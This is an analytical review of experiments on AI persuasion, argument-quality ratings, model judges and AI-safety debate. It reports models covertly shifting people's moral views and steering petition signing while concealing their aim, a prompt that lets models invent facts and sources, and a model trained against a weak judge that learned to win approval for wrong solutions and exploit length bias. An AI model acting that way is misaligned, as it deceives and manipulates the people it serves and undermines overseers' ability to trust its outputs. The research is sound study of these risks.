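*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of shorter conversations with 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the chats, it tried to change their rating without telling them. In the other four, it discussed something neutral, such as cats and dogs.

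The chatbot argued for a stricter view if the participant's rating was below 5 and a more lenient one if it was above 5. To make people stricter, it cited considerations such as irreversible harm and neglected alternatives, and to make them more lenient, it cited the person's motives and the pressure they were under. All of these can be good reasons, but the chatbot's instructions determined which ones the participant heard. The table covers the 26 people who had both kinds of persuasive chat and returned two weeks later.

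| Chatbot's aim | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient view | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Neutral chat | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The same method made people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. But every shift after a persuasive chat was toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way even without persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing the ratings with those from neutral chats about acts that had similar starting scores. Only the persuasive chats had changed ratings immediately afterward, which is fairly good evidence of a short-term effect.

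The claim of a lasting effect is weaker. The paper reports that the effect grew over two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from the ratings right after the chats. By the two-week follow-up, high ratings in the neutral condition had also fallen, so part of the lasting shift toward leniency would probably have happened without persuasion.

The researchers also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likable and convincing. The study did not directly ask participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their views, and a person can notice an attempt at persuasion without disliking it.

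### Counterarguments for younger and older adults

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) had a model argue against people's judgments. Participants, 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, judged the footbridge dilemma and the switch dilemma, in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead of five. They then watched a video of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite answer, read the argument aloud and judged the dilemma again.

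| Dilemma | Younger adults who reversed | Older adults who reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The age difference in reversals was not statistically significant, although older adults moved further along the scale in the switch dilemma. Only 12 percent of them had used a language model before, compared with 84 percent of the younger group, so unfamiliarity could explain some of the difference. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who did not.

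Trust in AI did not predict who would reverse their judgment. In both dilemmas, people who had found their first judgment difficult were more likely to change it. In the switch dilemma, people who had been less confident were also more likely to do so. This fits the idea that people reconsider when they are torn, regardless of who prompts them.

Even a move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal. An experimenter also reminded each person of their first answer before playing the argument against it, which may have made a change seem expected. Tamura and colleagues had no control group, so they could not measure how many people would have changed their answer anyway. They also took no later measurement, so they could not tell whether the changes lasted.

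### What opposite shifts imply

The way researchers decide which side a model takes affects how much an experiment can show about argument quality.

| Experiment | Participants | Last measurement | How researchers set the model's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landes and colleagues, second study | 490 | Same session | At random |
| Krügel and colleagues | 1,269 | Same session | At random |
| Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | 124 | Two weeks | At random |
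| Lyu and colleagues, second experiment | 274 | Same session | At random |
| Teng and colleagues | 53 | Two weeks | Opposite to the first rating |
| Tamura and colleagues | 130 | Same session | Opposite to the first judgment |

Suppose people are randomly assigned to hear either that it is right to push the stranger or that it is wrong. On average, the two groups start with the same view. If each group then moves toward the side it heard, one of them has moved away from the better-supported answer, whichever answer that is. That group's change followed the side it happened to hear and not the overall balance of reasons.

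This inference holds only if people start from the same view, so it does not apply to the studies by Teng and colleagues or Tamura and colleagues. If a lenient person becomes stricter and a strict person becomes more lenient, both may be correcting an exaggerated view.

Advice can move people toward a worse answer only if one side is better supported. In the footbridge dilemma, the reasons for and against pushing may be equally strong, since different schools of ethics have long given different answers. If the reasons are equally strong, neither group has moved toward a worse answer. And if a moral question has no right answer, it may have no better-supported side.

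Even when one side is better, both groups may have responded sensibly to what they heard, since someone who hears three good points for an option and none against it has reason to favor it. Their opposite shifts show that a person's conclusion can depend on which arguments someone chose to give them, not that people are bad at judging arguments. That dependence is enough to make persuasion a poor guide to the better answer.

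This defense of the listeners is weaker if they know how the adviser's side was chosen. Someone who knows that a coin toss decided it should expect a respectable case either way, so only a case that is better or worse than expected should change their mind. If listeners judge that well, those who hear either side should on average move toward the better one. The participants in these moral experiments did not know that chance had set the adviser's side. The voters whom Lin and colleagues studied did know that the AI would try to persuade them, yet the views of those who heard opposite sides still moved apart.

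In the second study by Landes and colleagues, selfish advice moved people further than unselfish advice. This doesn't necessarily mean that the selfish advice made the better case, because people may have had more room to move in that direction. Participants in the third study, which used similar dilemmas, began well toward the unselfish end of the scale.

The type of moral advice that persuades people more also varies between experiments. In *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) found that duty-based advice changed people's choices in nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone, while advice based on consequences hardly did. With the models that Lyu and colleagues built, both approaches worked about equally well.

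In another experiment, Wolff avoided the problem of each group hearing only one side by giving people advice from both an AI and a human on the same dilemma. When the two disagreed, people's choices depended on what the advice said and how helpful they found it, not on which adviser was human. This suggests that the content of advice matters when people have more than one recommendation to choose from. But they may have found one piece of advice more helpful because it matched what they already thought.

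## Ratings of argument quality compared with persuasion

Landes and colleagues wrote reasons that were plainly sensible or plainly absurd, but most arguments fall somewhere in between. To study those, researchers can ask raters to score the quality of each argument and compare the scores with how much listeners changed their views. The comparison is informative only if the raters judge something other than how convincing the argument sounds.

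### A scheme for scoring arguments

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) combines older theories of argument into a scheme that rates three aspects of quality. The logical aspect is whether the reasons support the conclusion, the rhetorical aspect is whether the text would persuade its audience, and the dialectical aspect is whether it helps to settle the disagreement. Each aspect has a main score and several more detailed ones, for a total of 15 scores including one for overall quality.

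Three of the researchers scored posts from debate websites from 1 (low) to 3 (high). In one post, the writer argues for banning plastic water bottles because they pollute the land and contain only filtered tap water. The writer makes an exception for emergencies such as Hurricane Katrina, and adds that big companies get "1000% of the profit". The table shows each researcher's scores for this post.

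| Side | Dimension | What the rater judges | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | **Cogency** | Whether the reasons justify the conclusion | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| | Local acceptability | Whether the premises are worth believing | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| | Local relevance | Whether they bear on the conclusion | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Local sufficiency | Whether they give it enough support | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rhetorical | **Effectiveness** | Whether it would persuade the audience | 3 | 1 | 2 |
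| | Credibility | Whether the author seems trustworthy | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| | Emotional appeal | Whether it stirs helpful emotions | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| | Clarity | Whether the language is clear | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| | Appropriateness | Whether the style suits the issue | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| | Arrangement | Whether the points come in a good order | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Dialectical | **Reasonableness** | Whether it helps to resolve the issue | 3 | 2 | 3 |
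| | Global acceptability | Whether the audience would accept this way of arguing | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| | Global relevance | Whether it brings the issue closer to a conclusion | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| | Global sufficiency | Whether it answers likely objections | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| | **Overall quality** | Everything together | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Two of the three raters gave the premises the top score for acceptability, although nobody can receive 1000 percent of a profit. They may have read the figure as a clumsy way of saying that profits are large. Under this scheme, as under Govier's criterion, raters judge whether a premise is worth believing, not whether it is true, so the scheme has the same weakness with invented statistics.

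The logical scores and the score for answering objections come closest to argument quality in the sense used here. Effectiveness is a forecast of persuasion, so if researchers include it in an overall score and then find that highly rated arguments persuade more, the result is partly circular, as in the older experiments that O'Keefe criticized.

In *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) point out that even an invalid argument can score highly by rhetorical standards if it convinces the crowd. They also argue that raters can't judge the dialectical side of an isolated argument, because they need to know its audience and the opposing case.

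### How far trained raters agree

Wachsmuth and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In a trial with seven raters, alpha was at most 0.22 for any dimension. The researchers then discussed their disagreements, rewrote the guidelines and chose three raters for the main study. Even for the two who agreed most, alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality.

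All three raters gave the same score to between 17 and 45 percent of the posts, depending on the dimension. At least two agreed on 88 to 98 percent, but with only three possible scores, at least two would agree 78 percent of the time if they all picked at random.

Posts that scored high for cogency usually also scored high for effectiveness (correlation 0.81). This may be because good reasoning persuades people, but nobody measured whether these posts persuaded anyone. The raters may also have let their general impression of each post influence every score.

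Length seems to have contributed to that impression. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained simple programs to predict the scores from features of the text. Predicting the average overall quality score for every post gave a typical error of 0.45 points. A program that used only length reduced the error to 0.36, and one that used eight kinds of feature did no better. Longer posts tended to score higher, which Wachsmuth and Werner say casts doubt on the validity of the scores. Longer posts may deserve somewhat higher scores because they have room for more reasons, but a rater who rewards length itself makes the same mistake as a listener who judges an argument by its number of claims.

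### Anthropic's early experiment

In 2024, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. It compared arguments by several Claude models with arguments by people who were not persuasion experts. The study had 3,832 participants and 56 claims about fairly new issues, such as rules for AI companions. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favor, and rated their support again. Each model wrote with four prompts:

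- **Compelling case:** convince someone who is undecided, skeptical or opposed.
- **Expert role-play:** write like a persuasion expert, using emotion, logic and credibility.
- **Logical reasoning:** justify the position with convincing logic.
- **Deceptive:** make the most convincing case, inventing facts, statistics and sources if useful.

The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall. Rhetorical and emotional language worked less well than logical reasoning and evidence, even when the evidence was inaccurate. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, was about as persuasive as the human writers when averaged over the four prompts. Most readers shifted their position by one point or not at all.

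The false statements may not have caused this result, because Anthropic compared whole prompts, and permission to lie may change an argument in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that similar permission did not make arguments on political issues more persuasive, perhaps because real evidence is easier to find on those issues than on new ones such as AI companions. In Anthropic's control condition, arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, hardly changed anyone's mind.

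Anthropic also tried using models instead of human readers to score the arguments' persuasiveness, but the models' scores did not correlate well with people's judgments. Anthropic suggested that models might favor their own writing, agree too readily with any argument, or lack the social understanding needed to predict what persuades people.

### Features of the text

Carrasco-Farré (2024) compared arguments written by models and people in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* and found no significant difference in emotional content. According to the summary in *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), the models' arguments had more complex grammar and more moral language. Neither feature makes an argument better or worse. The two sets of arguments were also about equally persuasive, so the comparison can't show whether either feature made the arguments more persuasive.

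*AI Argues Differently* (2025) comes closer to measuring quality than earlier work. It reports that models' replies on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their opinions, resemble textbook arguments more than human replies do. The models' replies are more cogent, give more justification and are more openly respectful. But a reply can have all these qualities and still rely on an invented source.

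*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compared the messages people rated as persuasive with those that preceded a change of mind. Among participants who eventually changed their opinion, messages in which the model asked about sources were the most likely to come just before a change, but participants most often rated messages that used their own stories as persuasive. Logical appeals preceded a change 50 percent of the time, but participants rated them as persuasive only 34 percent of the time. One participant rated a message as persuasive and then restated their original view more firmly. These results show that a person's rating of a message is a poor substitute for measuring their opinion. They do not show which strategy works best, because the figures leave out everyone who never changed their mind and the model may have used different strategies at different points in the conversation.

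### Models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly use models as judges. But recent models still respond to arguments differently from people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared how often replies to online posts persuaded people and models. Both responded more to replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility than to replies that used only one. But the models gave less weight to emotion and more to signs of credibility than people did. That could make them better or worse judges of quality, since a credential can be relevant evidence or an empty claim.

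People and model judges sometimes prefer the same arguments even though they value different qualities. In *ARGUS* (2026), both groups compared arguments from five systems and preferred the same system. The models gave more weight to complete structure, explicit reasoning and dense evidence, while people also valued vivid stories and natural writing. People described some arguments from another system as "correct but rigid".

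*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reports that models could not accurately tell strong arguments from weak ones, but the strong and weak labels came from the original studies with people. If those researchers based the labels on what people found convincing, a model that disagrees with the labels is not necessarily wrong about quality.

### Nine tests that rank models differently

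Researchers also use models in place of human listeners, which lowers the cost of testing many persuaders. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests of this kind on the same 15 models. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the listener and GPT-4o as the judge in tests that needed one. The last column shows how closely each test's ranking matched the average ranking from the other eight, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

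| What the model had to do | How the researchers scored it | Match with the other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Justify choosing one debate argument over another | A judge compared its reasons with GPT-4's | 0.85 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in the listener's stated intention | 0.61 |
| Argue for a subjective claim | Change in the listener's view | 0.59 |
| Rewrite a text to be more persuasive | A program trained on human comparisons scored it | 0.54 |
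| Get the listener to say a secret word without noticing | Whether it succeeded | 0.52 |
| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | A judge rated the attempt | 0.40 |
| Argue for a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Change in the other debaters' answers | 0.39 |
| Trick the listener into donating money | Dollars donated | 0.18 |
| Convince the listener of a false claim | The listener's answer | −0.37 |

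Seven different models came first on at least one test. The average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.25, leaving out the three-way debate, which gave unreliable results. Among the ten smaller models it was 0.35, because the weakest models ranked near the bottom on most tests. Among the five most advanced models it was 0.00, so the results of one test are almost useless for predicting which of them will do best on another.

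Part of the disagreement comes from models that refuse to do what a test requires. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to defend a false claim, it corrected the claim in 64 percent of attempts and so scored low. When it did defend the claim, it convinced the listener 91 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the median model. A model can therefore score low because it is unwilling to deceive, even if it would be very good at it. Across all the tests, leaving out open refusals raised the average correlation only to 0.34.

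The five tests of honest persuasion agreed moderately with one another (0.56), while the three reliable tests of manipulation agreed neither with them nor with each other. Encouragingly, the test most like a rating of reasons, the one about debate arguments, best matched the rest. But general ability may explain this, because more capable models did better on most of the honest tests. The correlation between persuading someone to eat less meat and arguing for a subjective claim fell from 0.56 to about zero after adjustment for ability. The more capable models may still have succeeded by giving better reasons, which the adjustment would also hide.

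No people took part as listeners. On the test about debate arguments, GPT-4o agreed with earlier human verdicts 77 percent of the time, but those verdicts are also ratings. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that studies comparing automated methods with people found strong agreement on argument scores but mixed agreement on changes in belief or behavior. Models can apparently predict how people will rate an argument more reliably than whether it will change their minds.

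### Rewarding a model for better arguments

If ratings captured argument quality, training a model to earn high ratings should make it reason better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested this on moral questions with Gemma-4 4B, a small model from Google.

The 156 dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and logic software checked that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight answers at a time, all arguing from an assigned ethical theory. It then judged its own answers by comparing every pair on the 15 dimensions that Wachsmuth and colleagues defined. It compared each pair in both orders, and if its choice changed, the pair counted as a tie. Training made the model more likely to write answers like the winners.

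The researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. When the small model chose the same argument in both orders, it agreed with the human raters 78.5 percent of the time. Agreement was 93.3 percent for the pairs with the largest difference in human ratings and 55 percent for nearly equal pairs. But the model made no consistent choice on 33.5 percent of pairs, so it reliably picked the human favorite in only about 52 percent of all pairs. A larger model, with 31 billion parameters, agreed with the experts in the study by Wachsmuth and colleagues about as well as they agreed with one another, which is a modest standard. The researchers did not use this larger model in the training.

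The table compares the small model before and after training on questions it had not practiced.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on a hard dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever told the story, in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
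| Identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive but no better at moral judgment. It used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "although" less often. It still sided with the narrator almost as often as before, so if two people described the same quarrel, it would often tell each of them that they were right. The larger model rechecked the answers and flagged acceptance of the user's framing far more often than the first check had, but the rate also rose in its ratings, from 54.3 to 58.6 percent.

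De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict needs a starting premise, and the easiest one to use is whatever the user has just said. The training did not penalize the model for accepting a false premise. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but another result fits it. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples made its verdicts even more consistent and led it to accept the user's framing in 29 percent of cases.

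Length again influenced the ratings, because the judge preferred longer answers. The researchers subtracted points from any answer that was long compared with the other seven, but this penalty could not stop all eight from getting longer together. The average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words.

The experiment used one small model, and no people rated the arguments it wrote after training. Those arguments may have been better without improving the model's judgment, or the judge may only have liked them more. In either case, higher ratings from the judge did not indicate whether the model would reach better conclusions.

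### What ratings can show

Raters can judge what is in the text, such as whether a reason is relevant and whether the argument answers an obvious objection. But without other sources, they can't spot an invented statistic or a missing fact any better than listeners can. This may be why participants in one study by Costello and colleagues rated the case for conspiracy theories stronger than the case against them.

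Raters can also respond to style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that they did so in an earlier study, in which people rated moral reasoning by ChatGPT and by university students. If fluent, confident writing impresses both raters and listeners, highly rated arguments will persuade more people even if neither group can tell whether an argument is well supported. A correlation between ratings and persuasion is therefore evidence that people are persuaded by arguments that seem strong to them, whether or not those arguments are strong.

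Ratings would be better evidence of argument quality if raters had time to check the facts, could see the best evidence for the other side, and scored logical support separately from expected persuasiveness. The arguments should also be similar in length and equally well written. If arguments that scored higher under those conditions also persuaded a separate group of listeners more, differences in quality would be a much more likely explanation for their success.

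## When models argue both sides before a judge

In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, models were nearly as persuasive when defending false answers as when defending true ones, but no one was there to contradict them. A two-sided debate adds an opponent who can. If one model cites a 75 percent fall in collisions at Hill Road School, the other can point out that Hill Road had the best result of the twelve schools. The opponent has a reason to look for such omissions because exposing them helps it win.

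In a debate, a judge reads both cases and picks a side, whereas most persuasion studies measure how far a listener's opinion moves on a scale. The judge argues for neither side, unlike the people who debated GPT-4. If the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often the judge picks it.

Much of this research comes from AI safety. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the honest side should usually win, even when the judge could not have found the answer alone.

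### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a model a science-fiction story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, both answers and the debate, but not the story. The researchers used only questions that careful readers had all answered correctly, so they knew which answer was right.

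The debate lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per side in each. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that matched the text exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only those. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The adviser could write up to 300 words per round, so judges had about the same amount to read in both formats.

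| Judge | Accuracy without help | With a lone adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges picked the right answer in 88 percent of the debates, so the side with the right answer was about 7.3 times as likely to win as the other side (a likelihood ratio of 88 / 12). Most of this advantage came from the debate, since people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time, a ratio of 1.5.

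Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive. In one method, a model drafted up to 16 versions of an argument, and a second model, which had not read the story and did not know the right answer, chose the most convincing one. This made model judges less accurate when they heard only a lone adviser with no opponent, because the adviser improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. In debates, the side with the right answer gained more, so the judges became more accurate.

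When human judges picked the wrong side after a debate, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

The verified quotations let judges check part of each argument's quality, because judges knew that the quoted words were really in the story. A debater could still quote them out of context, but its opponent could then quote the missing lines. Khan and colleagues warn that without this tool, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge could not find out.

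### When the judge can see the whole problem

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a debater could help the judge just by revealing a passage the judge had not seen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this advantage by using programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, a second agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. The researchers could check the verdict by running the program or comparing the puzzle solution with the answer key.

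Adding the critic improved the verdicts in three of the five combinations of models. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the other two combinations, the critic had no clear advantage over the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it as one. This explanation is plausible, but five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

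A judge can also reward something other than correctness. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve math problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model accepted its solution. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong solutions, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent before falling. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed much closer to that peak. But this worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer answers.

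### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones, to judge whether claims about it were true. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers.

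In some sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false, both citing sources the researchers had given them. In other sessions, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. Judges could ask questions in both formats. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before lone adviser | After lone adviser |
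|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and skeptical judges. The paper's summary reports a benefit of 15.2 points for mainstream judges, but this is the difference between their final accuracy after a debate and after a lone adviser. About half of that difference arose because the lone adviser lowered their accuracy. For skeptical judges, the same difference was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance.

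The lone adviser was particularly harmful when it was wrong. About half of the judges who began with the right answer changed their minds after hearing the adviser argue against it. Debate offered some protection, with mainstream judges going from right to wrong in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of sessions with a lone adviser.

The expert labels show whether a verdict was right, but not whether the winner argued better in that debate. A judge might pick the true side because of a weak argument or a lucky guess. The improvement in accuracy is still evidence that, on average, debates contained reasons that favored the truth and that judges responded to them.

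That improvement may be smaller when judges can't verify the evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question without the verified quotations that Khan and colleagues had provided. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debates, but it was roughly unchanged with a single adviser, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

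Because this group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, part of its improvement may be a return toward the average. When the researchers combined this group with another that had read debates in the same format, 61.3 percent of the verdicts were right, far below the 88 percent for debates about stories. Khan and colleagues had also trained and selected their judges, so the missing quotations may explain only part of the gap.

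Results for model judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Winning a debate can therefore be good evidence that an answer is correct with one judge and no evidence with another, even when the debaters are the same.

### Legal cases that divided the court

A verdict is harder to check when experts disagree about the right answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 such cases, all appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. Four advocate models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty model judges then read randomly chosen pairs of opposing arguments, always by different advocates. Some of the judges were the same model with more or less time to reason.

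The researchers could not count correct verdicts, so they measured how much the verdict depended on the advocate:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of cases each of two advocates won against the other, and *n* is the number they argued. Because each advocate was assigned a side at random, both should win about half their cases if advocacy makes no difference, for a score of about 0. If one advocate always wins, the score is 0.5.

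Average scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the judge, so the stronger advocate in a pair won 58 to 70 percent of the time. In each judge's most unequal pair, the stronger advocate won 63 to 91 percent of the time. If such an advocate wins for a landlord and then wins for the tenant in the same case, at most one of those wins can have gone to the side with the better case.

The stronger advocate may still have won by giving better arguments. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against itself and gave only one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. That side won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates between 51 and 68 percent. Legal content therefore seems to matter, but the difference was usually small.

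The researchers also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, about 10 more than expected by chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, and it was also the most successful advocate. But neither ranked GPT-4o last, although it was the least successful with the model judges. The graduates were asked which argument was more likely to persuade a judge, not which was better supported, so even close agreement would not have shown whether the more successful arguments were better supported.

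Some influences on the verdict were clearly unrelated to the quality of the arguments. When the researchers swapped the order of the two parties, between 11 and 58 percent of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. The judge whose verdicts changed most often, a version of GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, also had one of the lowest persuadability scores. It may have seemed hard to persuade only because it could not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. When given only an argument against its original verdict, it changed its verdict 82 percent of the time.

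### Moral disputes

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 personal disputes from an online forum where people ask who was in the wrong. The researchers chose disputes on which human opinion was evenly divided, so they had neither a correct answer nor a majority view to use as one.

The researchers instructed models to play people of different ages, genders, countries, social classes, political ideologies and personalities. Two personas that disagreed about a dispute exchanged arguments for up to five rounds. After each turn, the model rated who was more to blame, and the debate ended early if the two sides agreed. A persona won if its opponent adopted its original view, since there was no separate judge.

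Political ideology and personality had the largest effects. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often, and those on the libertarian left were especially likely to keep their original view. Personas low in agreeableness or openness also tended to keep theirs when a debate ended in agreement. They may have had better arguments, but a model playing a disagreeable person may also just hold its position until its opponent gives way.

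Liu, Song and colleagues had another model rate how much each side appealed to logic, emotion and credibility. Like the word counts from the debates with GPT-4, these ratings measure style and can't establish which side had the better case. Three of the four models also tended to blame the person telling the story, whatever persona they played, which may have given the side blaming that person an advantage before the debate began.

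Having a separate judge doesn't ensure that the better arguments win. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates. The models won more often when they defended the view they had given before the debate. But when GPT-5 compared the arguments that the same model had written for each side, it usually rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant, so the higher-rated arguments were often on the side that tended to lose.

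The judge's own opinion could explain this. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge picked the same side of a given question in about 85 percent of cases, whichever models were arguing. That side may have had the better case, or the judge may have favored it from the start. If the judge and the debaters had learned similar moral views in training, a debater would often win when defending its own view because the judge already shared it. When the debaters took turns, the judge also favored whoever spoke second.

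Researchers could still check parts of a moral debate. They could give one side a false claim or an irrelevant reason, then record whether the opponent exposes it and whether the verdict changes. They could also repeat the debate with the personas and speaking order reversed. If the same side keeps winning, neither the persona nor the order explains its success. But a judge with a fixed prejudice would also keep choosing the same side, so planting errors is the better test of whether the judge responds to reasons.

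## Actions and everyday conversations

Most experiments so far have measured opinions or verdicts, which people can state without giving anything up. Campaigns and companies usually want a signature, a donation or a sale. People may act because they heard a good argument, or because somebody asked them at the right moment. Everyday chatbot use also differs from the experiments, since people usually bring their own questions and nobody has told the model to persuade them.

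### Signing petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, on whether models could get people to sign real petitions. The causes included voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs on farms. Participants rated their support for one petition, then chatted for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. A control group chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Afterwards, participants could sign the petition with their name and email address. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed every step.

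The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. Participants also gave more money to the organization behind it, though the increase was only about 8 pence per person in the first experiment.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. In one, the model gave facts about the issue, using the information prompt that had raised claim density in the *Science* study. In another, it gave facts about what one person's action can achieve, much like the appeal that won more charity donations than professional canvassers did. In four others, it tried to stir emotions, described the participant as someone who acts on their values, asked them to imagine regretting inaction, or led them step by step toward a pledge. In the seventh, it helped them plan when and how to sign, and in the eighth, it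 could combine any of these methods.

The combined strategy raised petition signing by 23.7 points, the planning strategy by 21.2 and the pledge strategy by 20.6. Giving facts about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 points, although this was among the most effective ways to increase support for the petition. In the first experiment, the information prompt increased support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it was no better at getting signatures.

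Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a strategy's effect on support and its effect on signing. The estimates were 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. They are imprecise because there were so few conditions; by a rough calculation, the true correlation in the first experiment could be between about −0.5 and 0.55. Participants' reports of how much they learned are more informative. In both experiments, participants changed their opinions more in conditions where they felt they had learned more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they did not sign more often in those conditions (−0.15 and −0.16).

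An exploratory analysis suggests why. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. Someone who has wanted voting reform for years already has reasons to sign and may need only a reminder. In that case, signing is sensible but isn't evidence that the model made a good case.

Facts about the issue still produced about four-fifths as many extra signatures as the other strategies, so the experiment does not show that reasons are useless. But the experiment cannot show how much reasons contributed, because the control group's conversation never mentioned the petition. All eight strategies may have worked partly because the model brought up the cause and asked people to sign. Researchers could measure this by adding a group that the model only asks to sign, much as Landes and colleagues gave some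 participants a recommendation without reasons.

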